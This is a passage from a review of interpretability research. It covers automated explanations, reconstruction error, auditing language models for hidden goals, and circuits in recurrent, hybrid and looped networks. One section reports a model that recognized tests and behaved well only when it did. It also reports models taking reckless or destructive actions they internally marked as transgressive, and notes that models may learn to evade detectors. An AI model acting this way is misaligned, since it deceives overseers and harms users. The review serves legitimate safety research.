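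Newer systems describe effects as well as causes. *ADAG* (2026) records which inputs drive each part of an attribution graph and which outputs that part promotes. It then groups parts with similar profiles and has a language model describe each group. It tests this method on questions that researchers had already analyzed by hand, such as the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The system's groups can then be compared with the researchers' groups, although those are themselves interpretations.

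Barez and colleagues warn that automation can spread mistakes, because one explaining model may repeat the same error across millions of features, whereas different people make different errors. Researchers may also trust the model's fluent descriptions too much. The paper suggests that experts check a random sample, perhaps 5 per cent. For 30 million features, that would take more than 60 working years at five minutes per feature. A few thousand checks would be enough to estimate the overall error rate, but would probably miss a rare and dangerous mistake.

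Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* (May 2026) describe activations in English instead of using a dictionary of features. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to write a paragraph describing an activation, and another network to reconstruct the activation from the paragraph. If the reconstruction is close, the paragraph must contain much of the information in the activation. But some of its statements may still be false, because a false detail may barely worsen the reconstruction or may even improve it.

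In one case, researchers could check the descriptions against the model's training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped Anthropic find the data that had caused this.

### How much the explanations cover

The automaton that Giles and colleagues extracted gave an output for every possible string. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even their successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and they published a selection of the cases that worked.

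Ameisen and colleagues provide measurements that rely less on judgment. These are the results for their largest dictionaries:

| | Small 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The error is roughly the share of the feedforward networks' output that the features don't reproduce. It was almost twice as large in Haiku as in the small model, even with three times as many features. Larger models are therefore harder to explain completely.

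Small errors also add up. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with features in place of its feedforward networks, it chose the same next token as the original on only half the test prompts. They had excluded prompts that were too easy or that the original model got wrong.

One example graph, built with the cross-layer transcoder, had a completeness score of 0.80, meaning that features and tokens, rather than error terms, supplied about 80 per cent of the input to the important parts of the graph. Its replacement score was 0.61, meaning that 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37, so the cross-layer transcoder's advantage was almost entirely in the replacement score. Its shorter paths probably help, because error terms can enter at every step. In another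 graph, for an analogy between capital cities, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

However, shorter paths are not always more accurate. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests the method on a toy model whose real circuit is known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that produced the same output, and the sparsity penalty encouraged this. Part of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.61 may therefore come from leaving out steps that the model performs.

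Attention leaves a different kind of gap, because the graphs take its weights as given. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right date.

Incomplete explanations are older than large language models, since the linear approximations of sentiment LSTMs also accumulated errors.

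### Looking for hidden objectives

Researchers can test interpretability methods on a large model by training it to have a property they know in advance. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to pursue a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Barez and colleagues note that the auditing teams used different techniques, so the techniques could be compared. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders were useful for extracting the goal.

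Giles and colleagues had used much the same design with their unseen automaton. In both cases, blinding keeps researchers from reading the expected answer into the network. But a goal deliberately trained into a model may leave clearer traces than one that arises by accident. Auditors in such an exercise also expect to find something, whereas in a real audit there may be nothing to find.

AI agents can now carry out such audits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that agents with these autoencoders did better than agents with other tools at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which may reveal the planted goal.

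Anthropic faced a harder problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which nobody had planted anything. Its rate of misaligned behavior on existing safety tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the investigation by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. The team used the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to make a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change behavior. Subtracting the vector weakened the model's recognition of tests, and the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 per cent.

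The 8 per cent is hard to interpret because subtracting a vector may also damage the model in other ways, and some of the bad behavior could be a side effect. The DeepMind team calls ruling this out a core difficulty of such work. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would help to test for it, but the 8 per cent still couldn't be compared with the true rate outside tests, which nobody knows.

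Natural language autoencoders offer another way to look for signs that a model recognizes a test. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that their descriptions mentioned an evaluation on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. Real coding requests would be a fairer comparison, because the benchmark differs from ordinary conversation in subject as well as purpose.

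Developers have begun to include evidence from inside the model in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks published with new models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. This would be hard to establish from behavior alone, because a model that did not recognize the harm might act the same way. If the model already represents what counts as harmful, teaching it that information won't fix the problem.

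"Aware" is a strong word for such evidence. As with probes, a representation of wrongdoing may be active during an action without affecting the model's choice. Anthropic's April 2026 card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on internal representations that mediate destructive actions, so the company was already asking whether such representations affect what a model does.

### Complete accounts or practical tests

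Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing complete explanations of large models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up this aim during 2025. Its leader explained the decision in a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team now judges research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a long-term safety goal. It tries simple methods such as prompting and probes first, and develops new ones only if those fail.

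The team's work on sparse autoencoders was one reason. The team had compared them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. But nobody knew what a smaller reconstruction error meant for understanding a model, and the team felt it had learned little in the first six months. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, autoencoders then did no better than a vector from a single pair of prompts, which seemed to confirm the team's doubts.

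The DeepMind team also lists obstacles to explaining a model completely. One is self-repair, in which other components compensate for a component that researchers remove, as the backup heads did in the circuit for Mary and John. Another is that models now reason at length and use tools. A circuit usually explains the choice of one token, while an agent's decision may depend on thousands of tokens and on the results of programs it has run.

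Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared practical methods to debugging a program with print statements, each of which gives a little, possibly misleading information. Full understanding, Gao argued, would be more like using a debugger. It would also help researchers predict whether a safety method will still work on future models, which may be very different from current ones.

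As evidence of progress, Gao compares recent work with the 2022 circuit for Mary and John, which contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each (1,664 in total) and leaves the feedforward networks unexplained. OpenAI's researchers have since explained behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models they trained from scratch to have few connections. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder, but expects that the approach can be extended to existing models.

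Gao wants the field to use stricter tests. One is to replace a model's real activations with ones predicted from written explanations and see whether the model still performs well. Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Tigges and colleagues had more success with a similar test in 2026, but they replaced one neuron at a time, which is much easier than replacing everything at once because errors can't build up.

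A commenter on Gao's post objected that full human understanding is impossible, since a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold. The commenter added that if the aim is only to answer particular questions more reliably, it's unclear how this differs from the practical approach. Another commenter defended the ambitious aim, arguing that if developers train a model against a simple detector, the model may learn to evade the detector instead of behaving better. On this view, a full explanation might be harder to evade and would show developers what to fix.

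One reply to the DeepMind team's post objected that the practical approach may discourage the most important discoveries by choosing projects for their expected benefits, since nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. The team does allow researchers to follow their curiosity, but recommends that they set a time limit, aim for two weeks, and then look for a task that can test what they have found.

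The two sides agree more than one would expect from their labels. The DeepMind team doesn't want ambitious research to stop, and it accepts a successful prediction as a proxy task even if the prediction has no obvious use. The Haiku line-break study's predictions about disruptive strings would count. The two sides still disagree about whether a more faithful explanation is progress before it helps with any task. The answer depends partly on time, because a team that expects very powerful systems within a few years has good reason to prefer methods that already work, even if they may later fail.

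Paul Christiano favors complete explanations of models, which people may never read. *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes a plan at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to find these explanations by automated search, much as training finds weights. A good explanation could be used to predict how often a model solves a type of mathematics problem without running the model on any such problems. Christiano thinks that such explanations very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the model. He puts the chance of reaching the center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. The plan drops the requirement, shared by Elman, Giles and the circuit researchers, that a person should be able to follow the result.

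### Scale and motive

Scale alone doesn't seem to have changed the questions researchers asked. BERT was larger than the recurrent models that language researchers had studied before it, but they kept asking about syntax and parts of speech. The Anthropic researchers who discovered induction heads were concerned about safety, but they began with transformers of one or two layers, which were small enough to analyze almost completely. Researchers concerned about safety therefore didn't have to accept partial explanations until they wanted to understand the systems people use.

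Researchers also have motives besides safety. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe safety as mechanistic interpretability's primary goal, but Simon and colleagues also give scientific curiosity and better engineering as reasons to seek a theory of deep learning. Many of the line-break and calendar studies would make sense even without concern about dangerous models.

Researchers needed both a new motive and more capable models before they would look for concealment. Elman's network could not recognize a test, so it would have made no sense to ask whether it behaved differently during one. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behavior.

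Automated description depends most directly on scale, because larger models have more components to describe and are also capable enough to write the descriptions. Karpathy and colleagues could not have used a language model to describe their 512 cells in 2015, because the best models then could barely write a coherent paragraph.

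## Applying transformer methods to recurrent models

Developers have returned to recurrent language models, mainly to save computation and memory. A transformer stores keys and values for every earlier token, and the total work of comparing tokens grows with the square of the text's length, whereas a recurrent state has a fixed size. Researchers can now try transformer interpretability methods on the kind of network where this research began. Barez and colleagues list the transfer of methods beyond transformers among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability.

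### States that change almost linearly

Older recurrent networks were slow to train because each step could not begin until the previous one had finished. Mamba and RWKV, two newer designs, avoid this delay. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) explains that their updates are associative, so a computer can combine several consecutive updates before it knows the state they will act on.

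Gated DeltaNet, a related design, shows what such an update looks like. *SPARE* (2026) gives it as

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − α_t S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

output = S_t q_t

The state S is a matrix. The network computes a query q, a key k and a value v from the current token, as an attention head does. It also computes two gates between 0 and 1, α for how much of the old state to keep and β for how strongly to write the new value. The product S k gives the value already stored under k, and the update moves that value towards v.

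Suppose each value is a single number, each key has two entries, and both gates are 1. Storing 3 under the key (1, 0) gives the state (3, 0). If the next token stores 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8), reading the state with that key gives 1.8 before the update. The update therefore adds the difference, 3.2, times the key, and the state becomes (4.92, 2.56). The second key now returns 5, but the first returns 4.92 instead of 3. Perpendicular keys would not interfere, but with two entries, at most two keys can be perpendicular to each other. The problem resembles superposition, and it helps explain why recurrent models are poor at recalling exact details from earlier in a text.

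For a given token, the new models update their state by multiplying it by one matrix and adding another, with no tanh in between. Two successive updates are equivalent to a single update of the same form, so a computer can combine the updates for a long text in pairs, much as transformers can when they simulate automata. An LSTM's updates can't be combined this way because its gates depend on the previous hidden state. The new models are still nonlinear as a whole, because their gates and keys depend nonlinearly on the tokens and, in higher layers, on the output of lower layers.

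Many recent open models are hybrids of recurrent layers and a smaller number of attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Moonshot's Kimi Linear and IBM's Granite 4.0-H as examples. The Qwen3.5 models in the study have three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. The Granite models have four attention layers out of 40, and the rest use Mamba-2. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder on Qwen3.5 is therefore already applying the method to a largely recurrent model.

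### Steering, lenses and hidden knowledge

Paulo and colleagues tried three transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV models. Their closest comparison was between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text.

Paulo and colleagues first computed steering vectors for seven behaviors, such as sycophancy or a survival instinct, from pairs of contrasting answers. Adding a vector changed the probability of its behavior by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in BTLM, and had little effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. A larger RWKV model responded less strongly than Llama 2 but more consistently. For all the models, these figures are higher than steering a typical layer would give, because the researchers reported the layer with the largest effect at each steering strength.

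The tuned lens also worked, predicting the next token better than the logit lens at every layer and improving with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses returned the input token instead of a prediction. Mamba uses the same matrix to look up tokens and to produce its output, so a vector that has hardly changed decodes to the token it came from.

For the third test, they fine-tuned models to answer truthfully when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and falsely when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained probes on easy "Alice" questions and tested them on hard "Bob" questions. A logistic probe identified the correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM, where 0.5 is chance. Scores varied widely between subjects. In Mamba, the same probe scored 0.97 on sentiment classification but no better than chance on two of the arithmetic tasks. A detector meant to flag the "Bob"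 prompts as unusual did slightly worse in Mamba than in BTLM.

All three methods read or change the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have. Their success on these models is good evidence that they don't depend on attention. We learn less about recurrence from it, because none of the methods has to deal with the state that the model carries from word to word.

Paulo and colleagues also steered RWKV's recurrent state directly, which they called state steering. They computed the difference between the model's states after "Use French" and "Write in English", and added half of it to the state once, just before the model's reply. The model then replied in French with a story about dogs. Ordinary steering adds a vector at every token, but a single change was enough here because the model carries its state forward. Steering the state and the activations together had a slightly larger effect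 than steering either alone, but a smaller one than the sum of the two. They suggest this is because changing the activations already changes the state.

### Circuits in Mamba and in hybrids

Unlike Paulo and colleagues, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for circuits. Their 2024 study used the task of choosing between Mary and John. A summary of the work from MATS, a research training program, describes layer 39 of their Mamba model as a bottleneck. A convolution in that layer mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. This moves names one position forward, and the layer's state then stores them linearly. The first head of a transformer's induction circuit also copies information one position forward, so transformers and Mamba may perform the same step through different mechanisms.

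Zeng and colleagues tested what recurrent layers contribute to lookup in hybrid models. They gave models a list of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Removing the first recurrent layer cut accuracy to 5 per cent or less in every model they studied, even though an attention layer can search the list directly.

The main experiment was a form of activation patching in Qwen3.5-9B. Zeng and colleagues used pairs of prompts that had the same list but asked about different keys. They took the output of one block of three recurrent layers at the last position of the first prompt and inserted it into the second. In 99 of 100 pairs, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Patching any other block had no effect. The block that mattered comes just before the attention layer that finds the matching entry, and it supplies the query for that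 lookup.

Removing the same block left accuracy at 100 per cent in this model, because later attention layers compensated. In Granite 1B, removing the equivalent block reduced accuracy to zero. A researcher relying on ablation alone would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about the block's importance in the two models.

In the patching experiment, the attention layers could still read the original question and override the patch, but they did not.

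Replacing this block in a Granite model with the one from Qwen3.5 restored accuracy to 92–94 per cent without changing either model's weights. Separately trained models don't share a coordinate system, so such a transfer needs some translation between them, and that translation might account for part of the restored accuracy.

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied the gate in Mamba that sets how strongly each token overwrites the state. This gate opens unusually wide at boundaries such as the start of a text or a new line. In Mamba-2, channels are grouped into heads, and the channels in each head share a gate. Jiang and Zhang identified 254 heads, about 5 per cent of the total, whose gates responded specifically to the start of the text. Ablating these heads made the predictions that followed much worse and reduced the model's score on a simple retrieval test from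 30 out of 30 to zero.

Another set of heads, which shared only 13 with the first, had at least as large an effect, so it would be misleading to call the first set the circuit for handling the start of a text. Changing the gates' input changed the loss by at most 0.16, while suppressing the heads' output changed it by between 1.5 and 7.3. The signal used to identify the heads was therefore not the main reason they mattered. In the older Mamba-1, where every channel has its own gate, the units with this signal were also the ones that mattered.

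*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) used patching to test Mamba circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. These circuits scored 0.72 for necessity but 0.58 for sufficiency, and circuits built from probes scored lower on both. The paper concludes that Mamba spreads its computation over several cooperating circuits, although incomplete circuits would produce the same pattern.

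### A code that linear methods miss

Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders mostly assume that features are directions. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small recurrent networks that break this assumption. The networks were GRUs trained to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and repeat them in order. Those with only 64 hidden units got 97 per cent of the sequences right.

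These networks distinguish positions by magnitude. Suppose token A has the direction (1, 0) and token B has the direction (0, 1). The network adds the first token at full strength and the second at 0.4:

| Sequence | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| B, B | (0, 1.4) |
| B, A | (0.4, 1) |
| A, B | (1, 0.4) |
| A, A | (1.4, 0) |

To repeat "A, B", the network starts from (1, 0.4) and outputs A, the stronger token. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts it from the state, leaving (0, 0.4), so the next output is B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

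A linear probe can find the first token by checking which of the two numbers is larger. It can't find the second, because all four states lie on a straight line and the second token alternates B, A, B, A from one end to the other. No single threshold gets more than three of the four right, yet the network recovers every sequence.

Csordás and colleagues tested three explanations by trying to replace one token in a trained network's memory. Two of their methods searched for a separate set of directions for each position, or for each pair of neighboring positions. The third added the difference between two token vectors, scaled according to position. The table gives the percentage of successful replacements:

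| Hidden units | Directions for positions | Directions for pairs | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The evidence for the onion code is that only the magnitude method works in the smallest networks. Linear probes recovered 1 per cent of the sequences there, while a probe that peeled off one token at a time recovered 97 per cent. The last column alone would not prove much, because the magnitude method also works on large networks that have a separate set of directions for each position.

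Space is one reason for the difference. Giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction for each of nine positions would require 270 distinguishable directions, but the onion code needs only 30. The onion code also requires the network to receive its own outputs as inputs, because they determine what to subtract. When Csordás and colleagues withheld those outputs during training, networks of the same size learned a code that linear probes could mostly decode.

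The result disproves the strong claim that networks represent everything as directions, but it doesn't show that the exceptions are common. An onion code suits a memory that the network reads in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues found it only in small GRUs on one artificial task. They think large language models may be under similar pressure to save space, but they didn't test any. If such codes occur in those models, a sparse autoencoder might correctly find features for A and B, but a researcher could misread their strengths of 1 and 0.4 as how clearly each token is present, when they give its place in the sequence.

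*Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of superposition to such cases. It treats the need to remember as a demand on a network's limited space, in addition to the number of features.

### Following a circuit through time

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, point out that fixed-point analysis of recurrent networks often leaves it unclear which fixed point to linearize around, and that errors accumulate when it is used to reconstruct a whole path. They trained a second model alongside the network to switch between linear approximations.

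A newer approach linearizes at the states the network actually visits. In a simple tanh network, the effect of unit j on unit i at step t is

W_ij × (1 − h_i²)

where W_ij is the fixed weight and h_i is unit i's new value. If h_i is 0, the connection has its full strength. If h_i is 0.95, it has about a tenth of that. The same weight can therefore matter at one word and hardly at all at the next, so a diagram of the weights alone would be misleading.

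*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, a 2025 workshop paper, combines local linearization with ablations that last only a few steps. For example, ablating the LSTM unit that stores whether the subject is singular or plural for a whole sentence shows that the unit matters. Ablating it only between the subject and verb, and then only after the verb, would show when it matters. The method recovered the known circuit of a network that represents a position on a ring. In a network that had to store bits and follow different rules in different contexts, it found that the memory circuit stayed stable during a change of context while a separate gating circuit rearranged.

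The 2026 version, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, states that it adapts causal techniques from research on large language models, which makes it a documented case of methods passing from transformers back to recurrent networks. For neuroscience research, it applies these techniques to networks built to match the brain's anatomy and trained on a visual task, and finds that a class of inhibitory cells has a role in processing unexpected images.

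*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) used interventions in a similar way. It studied a network that imitated random switching between states and identified "kick-neurons" that push the network from one cluster of hidden states to another. Suppressing these neurons, or the noise that drives them, stopped the switching, but changing other neurons did not.

### A recurrent network that plans

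The most detailed recent account of a recurrent network concerns one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The network is a convolutional LSTM, so each channel of its hidden state is a grid that matches the board. It runs three rounds of computation before each move. It learned only from rewards, without being programmed to plan.

Earlier work found signs of planning in recurrent networks. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported that the network's plan improves with extra computation and that the agent learns to pause before moving. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues used probes to find plans in the network's activations and interventions to show that these plans affect its moves.

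In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then found that probes were mostly unnecessary. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 directly represent planned paths. In one of these "path channels", for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will later move right. Erasing the path channels' memory from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 58 percentage points, compared with 10 for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41 points, so the larger number of path channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

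Editing the channels also changed the agent's moves more reliably than editing along a probe's direction. The advantage was small for box movements (86 against 82 per cent) but large for the agent's own movements (53 against 21 per cent). Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also put weight on channels merely correlated with the plan.

They could then read part of the algorithm from the weights:

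1. Weights from the input mark the first squares of possible paths, near the boxes and the targets.
2. Recurrent weights extend each path by copying activation to the next square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights spread back along a path until the path disappears.
4. If two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

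Multiplying the weights in step 2 by 1.4 helped the agent solve a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. This test is demanding because it uses the explanation to improve the network, not just to disrupt it, but it covers only one puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the main mechanisms in four other separately trained networks. They could not label 21 of the channels.

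The ordinary recurrent networks discussed earlier have no weights reserved for the path from one word to another. This network has something close to that, because its convolutional weights connect neighboring squares and the direction of each connection corresponds to a direction on the board. The success may therefore depend on the convolutional layout, since a language model has no comparable spatial layout to guide the researcher.

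### Transformers that loop

Looped transformers reuse the same layers several times for each token. This makes them recurrent in depth, so researchers can again ask whether the state reaches a fixed point.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops and measured how far each layer's activations were from their final values. The activations settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a converted version of Llama, but kept drifting in Ouro. In the models that settled, each layer had its own fixed point, so the activations followed the same closed path on every loop. A PCA plot of the converted Llama shows this path, much as Elman's plots showed paths through a sentence.

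Eigenvalues also regain their old meaning, because the same weights act on every loop. If we leave out the nonlinear part, the update is

new state = A × old state + B × prompt

In the converted Llama, the largest eigenvalue of A was 0.48 in absolute value, so less than 3 per cent of a displacement would remain after five loops. Blayney and colleagues then trained small models in which they could set this value. With a value of 0.25, the model behaved consistently far beyond the 16 loops used in training. With a value of 1, its activations kept growing and its predictions got worse beyond 16 loops.

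These fixed points serve a different purpose from those in sentiment networks, where the position along a line of fixed points stored the memory of the review. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama receive the prompt again on every loop, so their state doesn't have to preserve it. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, note that training encourages such models to reach the same result from any random starting state. Noise fifty times as large as the starting state hardly affected them. Ouro receives the prompt only once, and noise four times as large as the state reduced its output to broken or unrelated text.

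A model's choice of token can also settle before its activations do. In six of the eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues tested, between 76 and 89 per cent of tokens were already final after the first loop, although the activations kept changing. In Huginn, tokens settled more gradually. Extra loops sometimes reduced accuracy. The smaller Ouro model, trained with four loops, predicted the prompt's next token with 60.5 per cent accuracy at its best and 58.0 per cent after six loops.

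Newer lenses give mixed results on these models. The logit lens suits Ouro because every loop ends at the point where the output matrix is normally applied to the activations. But Olszowiec and colleagues cite work by Wang and Reid in which a Jacobian lens failed at Ouro's loop boundaries and worked for only about two loops in Huginn. Errors in a linear approximation probably multiply from loop to loop.

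Developers disagree about whether looped models should have fixed points. According to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), one camp keeps the number of loops small and fixed, while the other trains models to converge and runs them for longer. The paper favors convergence because it saves resources. For example, a model that has converged can use one set of stored keys and values for all its loops. This cut memory use to a third in a model with five loops and lowered average scores across the paper's tests by at most 0.4 points.
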